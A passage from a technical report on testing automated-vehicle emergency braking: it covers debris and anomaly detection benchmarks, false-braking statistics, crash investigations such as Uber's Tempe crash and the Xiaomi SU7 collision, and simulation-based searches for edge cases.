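| 100 m | 4.8 pixels | 1.2 pixels | 6.9 pixels | 21 m |

An object's image shrinks in proportion to its distance, but the error in the estimated distance grows with the square of the distance. Pinggera and colleagues report detecting objects as low as 5 cm at 20 m. With a delay of half a second, a car can stop within 20 m from about 52 km/h on a dry road (braking at 8 m/s²) and about 43 km/h on a wet one (5 m/s²).

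They also published their recordings as the first public data set devoted to lost cargo. It has 112 stereo sequences with 37 types of object and 2,104 labelled frames. Nine of the objects in the test set never appear in the training set. According to the survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), the objects include toys and a group of harmless items, which a developer needs to measure false alarms.

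On the test set, the best methods covered about 40 percent of each obstacle's area on average, with three false boxes per image. At ten images a second, that would be 30 false boxes a second before tracking and other checks. In one scene, all the methods missed a square timber because it lay low. The team left objects under 5 cm out of the results because it regarded them as harmless.

Lidar measures distance directly and needs no texture, but its beams spread apart with distance. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) describes a lorry whose long-range lidars scan about 100 lines over a vertical angle of 30 degrees. If the lines are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are 26 cm apart at 50 m and 52 cm apart at 100 m, so a single scan has only about a 38 percent chance of hitting an object 20 cm high at 100 m. Software can separate obstacles from the road by removing the ground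 points and grouping the rest, but Nekrasov and colleagues warn that ground removal depends heavily on its settings and misses many smaller objects.

Occupancy prediction is a learned version of the same idea. The developer divides the space around the car into small cells, and a network estimates from the sensor data whether each cell is free or contains something solid. The network doesn't have to name the object, so a mattress can count as occupied space even if no mattress appeared in training. It still has to learn what solid things look like, and the cells have to be small enough to detect the debris that the safety claim covers. Covering 100 m in every direction with cells 20 cm wide takes a million cells at ground level, and covering 200 m takes four million. Ghilotti and colleagues cite this quadratic growth as an obstacle to long-range perception.

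### Scoring what looks unfamiliar

Anomaly segmentation gives every pixel or lidar point a score for how poorly it fits the known classes. The simplest version uses 1 minus the highest softmax probability. MaxLogit instead uses the highest raw class score, which can be low for an unfamiliar object even when the softmax probability is high. Some later methods also train on artificial outliers.

Most of the evidence on unfamiliar objects comes from a few small camera benchmarks. Fishyscapes reuses images from the Lost and Found dataset and adds a second set with objects pasted into ordinary street scenes. SegmentMeIfYouCan, from 2021, has one set of web images showing unusual objects and another showing obstacles staged on roads. Nekrasov and colleagues count 275 images in the test part of the Fishyscapes Lost and Found set and 382 in the staged-obstacle set.

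*OoDDINO* (2025) compares its method with earlier ones on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes. The last column of this selection shows the share of normal pixels a method flags when its threshold is low enough to find 95 percent of obstacle pixels.

| Method | Year | Average precision | Normal pixels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 2017 | 40.3% | 10.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 2018 | 56.6% | 11.2% |
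| DenseHybrid | 2022 | 69.8% | 5.1% |
| RPL | 2023 | 70.6% | 2.5% |
| OoDDINO | 2025 | 93.1% | 0.06% |

The progress is large, but these scores count pixels, so near objects dominate them. Through the Lost and Found camera, a tyre lying flat, 60 cm wide and 20 cm high, covers about 1,600 pixels at 20 m but only 63 at 100 m. A method that found every near tyre and missed every distant one could still score well. Even 0.06 percent of a two-megapixel image is about 1,250 pixels, as many as 20 distant tyres would cover. Separate results for each type of object would also help, but the labels may not allow them. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) criticises a German and Swiss data set that labels all 31 of its obstacle types as "obstacle".

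Nekrasov and colleagues built STU, a lidar dataset for testing whether models detect objects they weren't trained to recognise. It has 70 sequences with anomalies, 68 of them staged with objects that don't appear in the training data, such as chairs, buckets and surfboards. Most of the objects are less than a metre high. The labels reach 150 m, but the evaluation excludes many of the hardest cases because it stops at 50 m and omits objects with fewer than five lidar points.

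Li and colleagues improved the scores on STU by training with artificial debris. Their software picks a patch of road in a lidar scan and raises some of its points by a random amount that varies smoothly, to form a bump of arbitrary shape. On the validation set, a model trained to recognise leftover objects such as bins and parking meters as anomalies had an average precision of 2 percent. Training on the random bumps instead raised it to 67 percent, and the complete method reached 74 percent. The leftover objects were probably too repetitive to teach the model what debris generally looks like.

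The table below gives the results on the hidden test set. The last column is calculated from the benchmark's recognition score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of reports that are correct.

| Method | Average precision, points | Normal points flagged when 95% of debris points are found | Objects found | Reported objects that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 1.0% | 81.5% | 26.1% | about 1% |
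| Deep ensemble | 5.2% | 58.1% | 16.8% | about 8% |
| Li and colleagues | 61.3% | 3.3% | 25.6% | about 40% |

The new method found no more objects than MaxLogit did, but far fewer of its reports were false. An object counts as found only if the reported points overlap the true ones by at least 50 percent, so some objects counted as missed may have produced enough points to justify braking. Even so, a developer couldn't base a claim about debris on a method that finds a quarter of the objects within 50 m. The method found half of them on the validation set, so the results depend heavily on the choice of streets and objects.

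Flagging 3.3 percent of normal points also produces many false alarms. A scan contains about 100,000 points, of which only a few dozen belong to debris. The method would flag roughly 3,300 normal points to find the debris.

### Adding names after training

Open-vocabulary detection still uses a set of classes, but the developer can change them without retraining the model. It relies on models such as CLIP, which were trained on captioned pictures to turn both images and words into lists of numbers. The software compares the numbers for an image region with those for phrases such as "a ladder on the road" and selects the closest phrase. If cars start hitting fallen solar panels, the developer can add "solar panel" to the set of phrases.

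*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP to look for anomalies and filters them by position in the scene. With prompts describing unfamiliar objects, it reached an average precision of 75 percent on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes. OoDDINO had reported 93 percent a year earlier, although the paper describes its own result as the highest of all methods. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) raised an existing model's score on the validation images from 46.0 to 69.5 percent. These figures are also averages over pixels, so they don't show how performance falls with distance.

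An open-vocabulary model still chooses from a list of phrases, and an object missing from that list may match "road" better than any other phrase. Adding a phrase can also change how the software classifies everything else, so the developer has to repeat the false-alarm tests after each change. I expect the approach to work best when combined with geometric measurements, using the camera to suggest what an object is and the lidar or stereo pair to confirm that it has height.

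### Range and speed

Tests of a detector only within 50 m can support a claim that the car will stop in time from at most 88 km/h on a dry road and 72 km/h on a wet one, assuming the same delay and braking as before. On a motorway, a car travelling at 120 km/h needs 86 m to stop on a dry road and 128 m on a wet one. According to Ghilotti and colleagues, a fully loaded lorry at that speed needs 150 to 200 m.

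In one study, current models scored 31 to 99 percent lower on three-dimensional perception tasks beyond 150 m. Those results are for ordinary traffic, and small debris is likely to be harder still. The study's data set has a "road obstructions" class, but it combines lost cargo with potholes and traffic cones, so a good score might come mainly from cones.

### How rare debris produces false braking

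Suppose the detection software flags 10,000 objects or marks on the road, and 1 in 100 warrants braking. A later check accepts 90 percent of the ones that do and 1 percent of the rest. The car then brakes for 90 of the 100 real hazards and 99 of the 9,900 harmless objects or marks, so about 48 percent of its 189 braking events are justified.

In general, the justified share is

*J* = *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*u*)

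where *r* is the share of candidates that warrant braking, *s* the share of those that the check accepts, and *u* the share of harmless candidates that it accepts. If only 1 candidate in 1,000 warrants braking, *J* drops to 8 percent with the same check. To make 99 percent of the braking events justified in the original example, the developer would have to reduce *u* from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000 without losing any real hazards.

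If a car meets one candidate every 10 km, the original check causes 990 unjustified braking events per million kilometres. This is the figure to compare with the limit *f* in the safety claim.

A second check can help if its errors are independent of the first. Suppose it accepts 95 percent of real hazards and 5 percent of harmless candidates. The justified share rises to about 95 percent, and the share of real hazards missed rises from 10 to 14.5 percent. But the second check will often fail on the same objects as the first:

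- A plastic bag has height and shape, so stereo and lidar correctly report an object. The system has to judge from its appearance or movement that it is light, and a bag caught on a brick may look the same as an empty one.
- A steel plate over roadworks can reflect radar strongly but has almost no height. A second radar would repeat the error, whereas a good height measurement would correct it. US law includes a track test with a steel plate.
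- The shadow of an overpass may look like an object to a camera. Lidar would show a flat road, but a radar might detect the bridge itself and appear to confirm the camera's mistake.

The developer must therefore count false braking separately for each kind of harmless object, just as it must measure the missed-detection rate separately in each condition cell.

### False braking in service

NHTSA opened an investigation into false braking by certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a US trucking press article, lists the investigation as still active and describes 18 complaints of braking "without an actual roadway obstacle", some of which ended with the truck stopped in its lane. Land Line's article on the Paccar recall cites hundreds of reports for Freightliner and the related Western Star brand, including 24 that involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death.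 The 18 complaints may be only those that prompted the investigation.

Truck drivers commenting on a proposed AEB rule for heavy vehicles blamed other false activations on overpass shadows and on guardrails along bends. These accounts are plausible, but a driver can see only what was outside the truck when it braked, not what the software detected. Confirming the cause would require the sensor recordings.

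The best-known car investigation, into sudden slowing in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, turned out not to concern AEB. NHTSA opened it in February 2022 after complaints and closed it on 2 July 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* reports that the events occurred under cruise control and Tesla's driver-assistance systems. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph, and none stopped completely.

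Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* reports about 300 complaints when the investigation opened, then 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the closure. NHTSA credits Tesla's early 2022 software updates for the decline. The updates probably helped, but the number of complaints also depends on publicity. Complaints rose when Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, and again after it announced a recall over phantom braking that year.

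### Crashes into objects outside the claim

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui, China, killing all three people in it. The car was travelling at 116 km/h in assisted-driving mode when it reached roadworks that diverted traffic to the opposite carriageway. xdplus.cn's *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025) reports that the assistance system issued a warning and began to slow the car about 64 m before the obstacle, but AEB did not activate. The driver took over within a second, and the car hit the barrier at 97 km/h. The car was the standard version, which has no lidar, according to TRT World's *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation as company shares data*.

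According to Southern Metropolis Daily's *小米SU7事故后* (2025), Xiaomi said the car's AEB does not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones, water-filled barriers, stones and animals. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) gives a similar list that includes guardrails, and adds that the system can brake for a vehicle ahead at up to 135 km/h. Reports differ on what the car hit. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle claims three lives* summarises Xiaomi as attributing the lack of braking to a water-filled barrier, which the system did not support, while other accounts say the car hit concrete, and the roadworks may well have had both.

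Full braking from the moment of the warning would not have prevented the collision. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², the car would have needed 81 m to stop. It would have hit the barrier at about 59 km/h, with 62 percent less kinetic energy than at 97 km/h. Leaving barriers out of the list of objects can therefore lead to deaths even when the car could not have stopped in time.

Xiaomi later recalled 116,887 SU7 Standard cars. Jiemian News' *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 EVs over highway assist safety risk* attributes the recall to inadequate recognition, warning or handling by the highway assistance system in rare extreme scenarios. The recall notice doesn't mention adding new objects to AEB.

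Another SU7 without lidar drove into a large mound of earth after a bend on 13 June 2026. MGR Online's *Xiaomi SU7 พุ่งเหินที่เนินดินจนลอยกลางอากาศ ขณะเปิดระบบช่วยขับ* reports that AEB did not activate and the driver was unhurt. The road had not officially opened, so the mound was an unusual obstacle. Nobody has confirmed whether the version with lidar would have braked.

### What a developer can claim about debris

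"Detects debris" is too broad to test, because no sample of objects can represent everything that might fall off a lorry. A developer can instead claim a range of physical properties and test objects across it. For example:

| Property | Example of a claim | Reason for stating it |
|---|---|---|
| Height | At least 30 cm | Low objects cover few pixels, and a car can pass over some of them |
| Width and shape | At least 40 cm wide, without large gaps | A ladder has less surface to detect than a plank of the same size |
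| Material | Wood, rubber, steel, concrete, earth | Materials reflect radar and lidar differently |
| Distance | First detected at 50 m or more | This limits the claimed speed to 72 km/h on a wet road |
| Objects to ignore | Empty bags, flat steel plates, shadows | Without them, a system that brakes for everything would pass |

Three heights, five materials and four distances make 60 combinations, or 1,200 with the five weather states and four light levels used earlier. Tests in which the system detects boxes 20 cm and 40 cm high give some reason to expect it to detect a box 30 cm high, but not a tangle of wire of the same height.

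Developers should test with objects that they did not use in training, as with SMIRK's human figures, and report how many different objects the test included.

The claim in the table doesn't cover a timber 10 cm high, but hitting one can damage a car or throw a motorcyclist. If the system doesn't brake for such objects, the developer has to tell drivers so in terms they can act on, because most would expect a car that brakes for a parked van to brake for a concrete barrier too.

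## Searching for edge cases in simulation

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and found that Uber's software had failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. The car was testing a complete automated driving system, and its factory-fitted automatic emergency braking (AEB) switched off whenever that system drove. But AEB also depends on classifying objects and predicting their paths.

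| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Standing still, or along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
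| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. Calculating a speed takes at least two positions, so after each change the software treated the woman as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it labelled them a pedestrian continuously, and it never labelled her a pedestrian.

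The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this pause to prevent false braking, and expected the human operator to step in. The operator was looking down until about a second before impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The car was about 50 m away 2.6 seconds before impact, travelling at 72 km/h. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits the car needed about 42 m to stop, so a correct prediction at that moment could have prevented the crash.

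The conditions of the Uber crash were all ordinary. The road was dry and had street lighting, and one pedestrian was crossing with a bicycle away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing like this. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. If a dangerous combination occurs on average once in 100,000 trips, there is a 61 percent chance that 50,000 trips will miss it. When it does occur on a public road, someone may die. Developers therefore search for edge cases in simulators, where they can run thousands of approaches without hurting anyone.

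### Random variation

The simplest method is to choose a random value for each property of a scenario, run the simulation, and repeat, but this requires many runs. Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested an industrial pedestrian-braking system in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. They varied rain or snow, fog, visibility and the shape of the road, along with the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position. The weather and road settings alone had 11,242 combinations. A run took 1.2 minutes on average, so testing each combination with just one set of speeds and positions would take more than nine days.

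If a share *q* of all scenarios ends in failure, the chance that *n* random runs find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one in 1,000, a session of 125 runs, which takes two and a half hours, has about a 12 percent chance. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 3,000 runs, or 60 hours. Random runs do have the advantage that, if the developer draws the values as often as they occur on real roads, the share of runs that fail estimates the failure rate in the simulated world.

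### Search that shrinks the margin

A near miss is useful because a slightly different scenario might end in a collision. Search-based testing scores each run by how close it came to failure and builds the next scenarios from the worst ones.

The same group had introduced this approach in *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks*, on a system called PeVi that warns the driver about pedestrians but does not brake. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, describe the algorithm. It gives each run three scores: the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the warning area ahead of the car, and the smallest time to collision. Lower is more dangerous. The search then goes as follows:

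1. Run ten random scenarios.
2. Rank them. One scenario beats another if it is at least as dangerous on all three scores and more dangerous on at least one.
3. Choose parents by repeatedly drawing two scenarios and keeping the higher-ranked one.
4. Create new scenarios by blending the values of two parents, then shift some of the values by a small random amount.
5. Run the new scenarios, keep the ten most dangerous of old and new, and return to step 3 until the time runs out.

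In the original study, this search found dangerous scenarios more effectively than random testing. However, it can get stuck if ten scenarios cluster around a mildly dangerous situation, because small changes may never reach a worse one elsewhere.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues' 2018 study uses decision trees to guide the search. After several rounds, the software fits a tree to all the runs so far. The tree uses simple conditions, such as car speed above some value and visibility below another, to separate regions with many failures from regions with few. The next rounds search inside the dangerous regions, and the software uses their results to improve the tree. This method found 78 percent more distinct critical scenarios than the ordinary search. The tree also gives engineers a readable description of where the system fails.

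The definition of failure determines what a search can find. In the 2018 study, a scenario was critical if the system was more than 50 percent certain that it had detected a pedestrian and the car still hit the person at over 30 km/h, so runs in which the model never recognised the pedestrian did not count. This is reasonable for finding late braking, but a developer looking for missed detections needs a different score.

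### One search by hand

In a simplified example, a car travels at 50 km/h on a wet road in fog. A pedestrian starts 3 m to the side of its path, walks into it and stops there. The system brakes as soon as she is in the path and the camera can detect her. Detection requires at least 20 percent of her contrast to remain, which limits the detection distance to 0.54 times the visibility under the fog formula used earlier. With a delay of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 26.2 m to stop.

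The search varies the pedestrian's walking speed, her starting distance from the car, and the visibility. It scores each simulation by the gap left between her and the car when the car has stopped.

| Run | Walking speed | Start distance | Visibility | Distance when she enters the path | Camera's limit in fog | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 m/s | 80 m | 200 m | 52 m | 107 m | Stops with 26 m left |
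| 2 | 1.5 m/s | 70 m | 200 m | 42 m | 107 m | 16 m left: keep |
| 3 | 1.5 m/s | 70 m | 120 m | 42 m | 64 m | 16 m left: no change |
| 4 | 1.2 m/s | 70 m | 120 m | 35 m | 64 m | 9 m left: keep |
| 5 | 1.2 m/s | 60 m | 120 m | 25 m | 64 m | Collision: discard |
| 6 | 1.2 m/s | 70 m | 60 m | 35 m | 32 m | 6 m left: keep |
| 7 | 1.2 m/s | 70 m | 40 m | 35 m | 21 m | Collision at 25 km/h |

Run 5 ends in a collision, but the search discards it because the pedestrian entered the path 25 m ahead of the car and no system could have stopped in that distance. Without a rule that excludes unavoidable collisions, a search for small gaps increasingly selects cases where people step out directly in front of the bumper. In run 7 the pedestrian entered 35 m ahead, which left enough room to stop, but the car hit her because it failed to detect her in time, as fog hid her until she was 21 m away.

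Thickening the fog made no difference in run 3 because she was already visible when she entered the path. A developer who varied one factor at a time and stopped there might have concluded that fog was harmless. Starting from run 7, a few more runs would locate the boundary, at a visibility of about 49 m.

A real simulator has no formula to check against, so the search has only the scores to go on.

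### Adaptive stress testing

The methods described so far choose a scenario at the start and let it play out. Adaptive stress testing, which came out of research on aircraft collision avoidance, can change the scenario at every time step, for example by making the pedestrian hesitate or speed up, or by adding an error to a sensor reading. A reinforcement-learning or tree-search algorithm searches for sequences of these disturbances that lead to a collision.

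Almost any system will fail if the disturbances are extreme enough, so the method looks for the most likely route to failure. It tries to maximise

Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ), summed over all time steps *t*

among sequences that end in a collision, where *p*(*x*ₜ) is the probability of the disturbance *x*ₜ. A run that ends without a collision gets a penalty that grows with the distance by which the car missed.

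Suppose the car would hit a pedestrian if the radar misjudged her position either once by four standard deviations or four times in a row by one. If errors are independent and normally distributed, an error of n standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by n²/2. The single large error lowers it by 8 and the four small ones by 2 in total, so the four small errors are e⁶, or about 400, times more likely, and an engineer should examine that case first.

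The ranking is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. If the developer treats misses in successive images as independent, ten in a row will seem almost impossible, even though one drop of water on the lens can cause them.

### Tests that need no right answer

To search for missed detections, testers need to know what the model should have detected. A simulator provides this information, but someone has to label recorded images. Metamorphic testing avoids labeling by comparing the model's outputs on two related inputs.

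Adding fog to a photograph doesn't move the people in it. So if a model draws a box around a pedestrian in the clear image, it should draw nearly the same box in the foggy one, for example with an overlap of at least 0.5. If the box moves or disappears, one of the outputs is wrong. Mirroring an image should also mirror the boxes. The mirroring test could be worthwhile for pedestrian braking because Bennaceur and colleagues found failures in their simulated braking system when pedestrians crossed from left to right.

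The developer has to state where each relation stops applying. In fog with a visibility of 40 m, a person 80 m away keeps only 0.2 percent of their contrast, so it would be wrong to expect a bounding box. Some plausible relations are false. For example, a slower car is not always safer, because it may arrive just as the pedestrian steps into its path, when a faster one would already have passed.

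Metamorphic tests can't establish a miss rate, because a model passes if it misses a child in both the clear and the foggy image. They also rely on artificial fog, which poorly predicted performance in real fog.

### Recorded images and closed-loop tests

In a test on recorded images, the model's output doesn't affect the images that follow. If it would have triggered braking at the twentieth image, the twenty-first still shows the view from a car that hasn't slowed. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car slows down, its nose dips, the camera's view changes, and a pedestrian ahead has more time to cross.

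That extra time can decide whether someone is hit. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated how the car's own AEB would have responded, with 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle. According to the NTSB, the AEB braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact, and the car avoided her in 17 of the 20. In those 17, the car slowed enough that she had left its path before it arrived, which no score on recorded images could have shown.

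In their paper on SMIRK, Borg and colleagues cite Haq and colleagues' finding that tests of the model alone miss many safety violations. Delay is one possible reason. When Bennaceur and colleagues switched to a larger detector, average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, which would have counted as an improvement in a test on images alone, but the car still braked too late for pedestrians at short distances. They attribute this to processing time, which rose from 5.6 to 7.2 milliseconds per image. The increase seems too short to be the whole explanation, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 cm in the extra 1.6 milliseconds.

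Closed-loop tests also show whether a false detection lasts long enough to cause false braking. Their images are artificial, however, so a developer needs tests on recorded images too, which contain real headlamp glare and sensor noise.

### The same tests in two simulators

A failure found in simulation may be a fault of the simulator. Ben Abdessalem's group and Borg checked this by moving PeVi and the search algorithm from PreScan to a second commercial simulator, Pro-SiVIC. They made the scene as simple as possible: a straight road, one pedestrian crossing from the right, no buildings, and no pedestrian shadow. Even so, the default pedestrian was a man in one simulator and a woman in the other, with different clothes and running styles, and only Pro-SiVIC had mountains on the horizon.

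They ran 40 searches of 150 minutes in each simulator and collected 400 scenarios from each. Every scenario was a collision or a near miss, which they defined as a gap of 1 m or less or a time to collision of half a second or less. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC ones, so the totals were similar. The team then ran each scenario in the other simulator.

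| | Found in PreScan, rerun in Pro-SiVIC | Found in Pro-SiVIC, rerun in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian missed at first | 229 | 236 |
| … and missed again | 78 | 212 |
| … but detected in the rerun | 45 | 0 |
| … but no longer a near miss | 106 | 24 |
| Pedestrian detected at first | 171 | 164 |
| … but missed in the rerun | 38 | 0 |
| Same verdict in both | 211 of 400 | 376 of 400 |

Only 34 percent of the failures found in PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 90 percent of those found in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. A developer who used PreScan alone might have spent months repairing failures, two-thirds of which depended on the choice of simulator. The developer would also have overlooked the 38 scenarios that produced a detection in PreScan but a miss in Pro-SiVIC.

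The two simulators also led to different explanations of PeVi's failures. Decision trees fitted to the simulation results linked the failures to car speeds above 68 km/h in PreScan, but to the pedestrian's direction and walking speed in Pro-SiVIC. The only finding common to both was that PeVi failed whenever the car travelled at 72 km/h or more.

Borg and colleagues traced part of the disagreement between the simulators to the scores. When they moved scenarios from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan, the distance between the pedestrian and the warning area differed by no more than 1 m in 87 percent of them. That distance depends mainly on simulated movement. Time to collision, which depends on the simulated sensor, differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49 percent. They recommend searching with scores that depend little on the sensor models, and relying mainly on failures that recur in several simulators.

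*Two is Better Than One* (2023) gives the second recommendation some further support. It combined two simulators to test a lane-keeping model, giving priority to failures that appeared in both. The combination predicted failures on a digital twin, a simulation built to match a particular vehicle, better than either simulator alone. But the twin is also a simulation, and two simulators can give the same wrong result, for instance if neither reproduces headlamps reflected in a wet road. Discarding every failure that appears in only one simulator is also risky, because that simulator may have the better camera model.

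### Simulated rain, darkness and radar

PeVi's scenarios took place in clear conditions, which are the easiest to simulate. The Tempe crash shows how much harder darkness is to simulate. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car towards an officer in dark clothes at the site, and the driver could see her from 194 m. In the recordings from Uber's cameras, the pedestrian became visible only about two seconds before impact, at roughly 38 m. Investigators found that visibility at the site was considerably better than in the video. A simulator that renders a dark road as a person would see it therefore gives the simulated camera far more information than a real camera would capture.

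Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors and had the AEB recognise the woman at 50 m. It placed the driver warning 2.5 seconds before impact, but the warning would have come later if Volvo's camera had performed like Uber's. The car could still have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, provided the camera recognised her within about 0.6 seconds. The simulation also favoured the AEB in other ways. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, while the NTSB describes the pedestrian function as working up to 69 km/h. In the three simulated collisions, the car hit her at less than 16 km/h, although the stated maximum speed reduction for a pedestrian is 45 km/h, which would leave about 25 km/h.

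To measure the gap between simulated and real conditions, a developer can record real encounters on a closed track and rebuild each one in the simulator, with the same positions, speeds, light and rain. The comparison has three levels:

- **The signal.** For a camera at night, this means noise, exposure and the spread of the headlamps. For radar, it means the strength and number of reflections, including those that bounce off the road or a guardrail first.
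- **The detections.** The developer checks whether the model misses the same people at the same distances.
- **The braking.** The developer compares when the car brakes and where it stops.

At any level, a simulator can match real averages and still get individual encounters wrong. Suppose the system misses 10 of 100 real encounters in rain and 10 of their 100 simulated copies, but only two of the misses are the same. Then only 20 percent of the simulated misses are also real misses, compared with 10 percent of all the encounters. A search in that simulator would mostly find failures that don't happen in reality.

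Agreement between simulation and reality in one condition is also weak evidence of agreement in another. A simulator can reproduce braking on dry asphalt to within a few centimetres and still draw raindrops that look nothing like those on a real windscreen. For radar, many simulators reduce an object to a few reflecting points, and SMIRK's spherical signatures are an extreme case. A search using such a model can't reveal that a wet cardboard box reflects radar differently from a dry one.

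### Generated driving scenes

Traditional simulators draw a scene from shapes and materials that an artist has prepared. Developers can now also train a generative model on recorded drives to produce the sensor data. Some methods reconstruct a real street from recordings and render it from positions the real car never occupied, so the simulated car can brake or change lanes. Others generate new scenes from a description, such as a mattress on an unlit road in rain. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, is among the companies that develop such models.

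Generative methods could narrow the gap in appearance between simulated and real images, because they learn reflections and sensor noise from real data. But they also create new problems for a safety case. A generated pedestrian may change shape from one image to the next, or fade out. If the model under test then stops detecting the pedestrian, the developer can't tell whether the model or the generator caused the error. The generator may also make rare objects look too clear in the dark, because its training data contains few nighttime examples of them.

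Published examples of generated scenes mostly show that the scenes look convincing to people, which is not enough for a safety case. The developer should keep some real drives out of the generator's training, generate copies of them, and compare the braking system's misses on the real and generated versions for each combination of conditions. Without that comparison, generated scenes can help find failures worth checking on a track, but passing them is only weak evidence that the system is safe.

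### From a failure to a changed requirement

A failure that passes these checks should lead to a change. In the framework Bennaceur and colleagues published in 2026, the engineer first checks whether the scenario lies within the system's stated operating conditions (its ODD). A collision in extreme fog may fall outside the ODD, in which case it shows that the ODD's boundary is poorly defined. If the scenario is within the ODD, the engineer looks for the underlying obstacle, a condition that makes the requirement impossible to satisfy. Many separate collisions with children, for example, might share the obstacle "pedestrian appears too small in the image". Grouping failures by obstacle prevents engineers from patching them one at a time.

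The team demonstrated this on a simulated car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a detector trained on ordinary photographs. Its search algorithm assembled scenarios from a grammar, a set of rules for combining pedestrians, weather and behaviour. The car consistently failed to brake for children. The team then tried repairs at different levels:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger detector | Higher average precision, but late braking at short distances remained |
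| 1,000 more labelled examples of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% |
| 50 labelled images of observed failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures remained |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| Explicit limits on visibility, delay and confidence | A narrower claim that the developer can test |

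The last change, like excluding fog from the ODD, doesn't alter the car, so it makes no pedestrian safer. Gentle braking at 30 percent confidence also has a drawback, because the car will brake for signs and shadows that reach 30 percent. Runs in which a pedestrian always crosses can't measure this unnecessary braking.

### Why retesting repaired failures overstates the gain

The team measured the fall from 100 to 0 percent on scenarios it had selected because the car failed in them. If chance plays some part in the failures, the failure rate on those scenarios would tend to fall even if the repair did nothing. For example, if a system fails at random in 10 percent of runs, whatever the scenario, and a developer runs 1,000 scenarios once and then reruns the 100 or so that failed without changing anything, about 90 will pass.

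A successful repair can also fix a smaller share of the dangerous scenarios than the retest suggests. Suppose 200 scenarios out of 10,000 cause a collision, and a search finds 20 of them. The developer retrains the model, which fixes all 20 and another 30 like them. Retesting those 20 shows a 100 percent improvement, but 150 of the 200 dangerous scenarios remain, so the true improvement is 25 percent. The retest would also miss any new failures that the retraining caused in scenarios that used to pass.

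In Bennaceur and colleagues' experiment, the additional examples of children came from CARLA, the simulator used for the tests. The detector may have learned what CARLA's children look like, which would help little with real ones. It may also have failed originally because it was trained on photographs and tested on computer graphics, since it was unreliable for adults too. The rise in successful braking in fog from 0 to 100 percent is also weak evidence if it comes from as few runs as the original fog test, which had five per type of pedestrian. A system that fails one time in five would pass all five runs about a third of the time.

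After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second pause. When Uber simulated the crash again, the new software recognised the woman 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This shows that the repair works for that crash, but not how the software would respond to someone pushing a pram or a shopping trolley. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but by then it was testing at up to 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, compared with 72 km/h before.

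A fairer retest uses failures that were not used in the repair. The developer can set aside some failures from each group before retraining, then run a new search from different starting scenarios, with pedestrian figures the model has not seen and preferably in a second simulator. The developer must also repeat the original tests, including those for false braking. If the new search finds failures about as quickly as the old one did, the repair has fixed some examples but left most of the problem in place. The share of searched scenarios that fail is still not a failure rate for the road, because the search is designed to find the worst cases.

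## Track tests of whole vehicles

A simulated result, good or bad, must be checked on a real car. On a closed track, the production camera, learned model, braking software and brakes all have to work together, and a dummy replaces the pedestrian.

### How a track test runs

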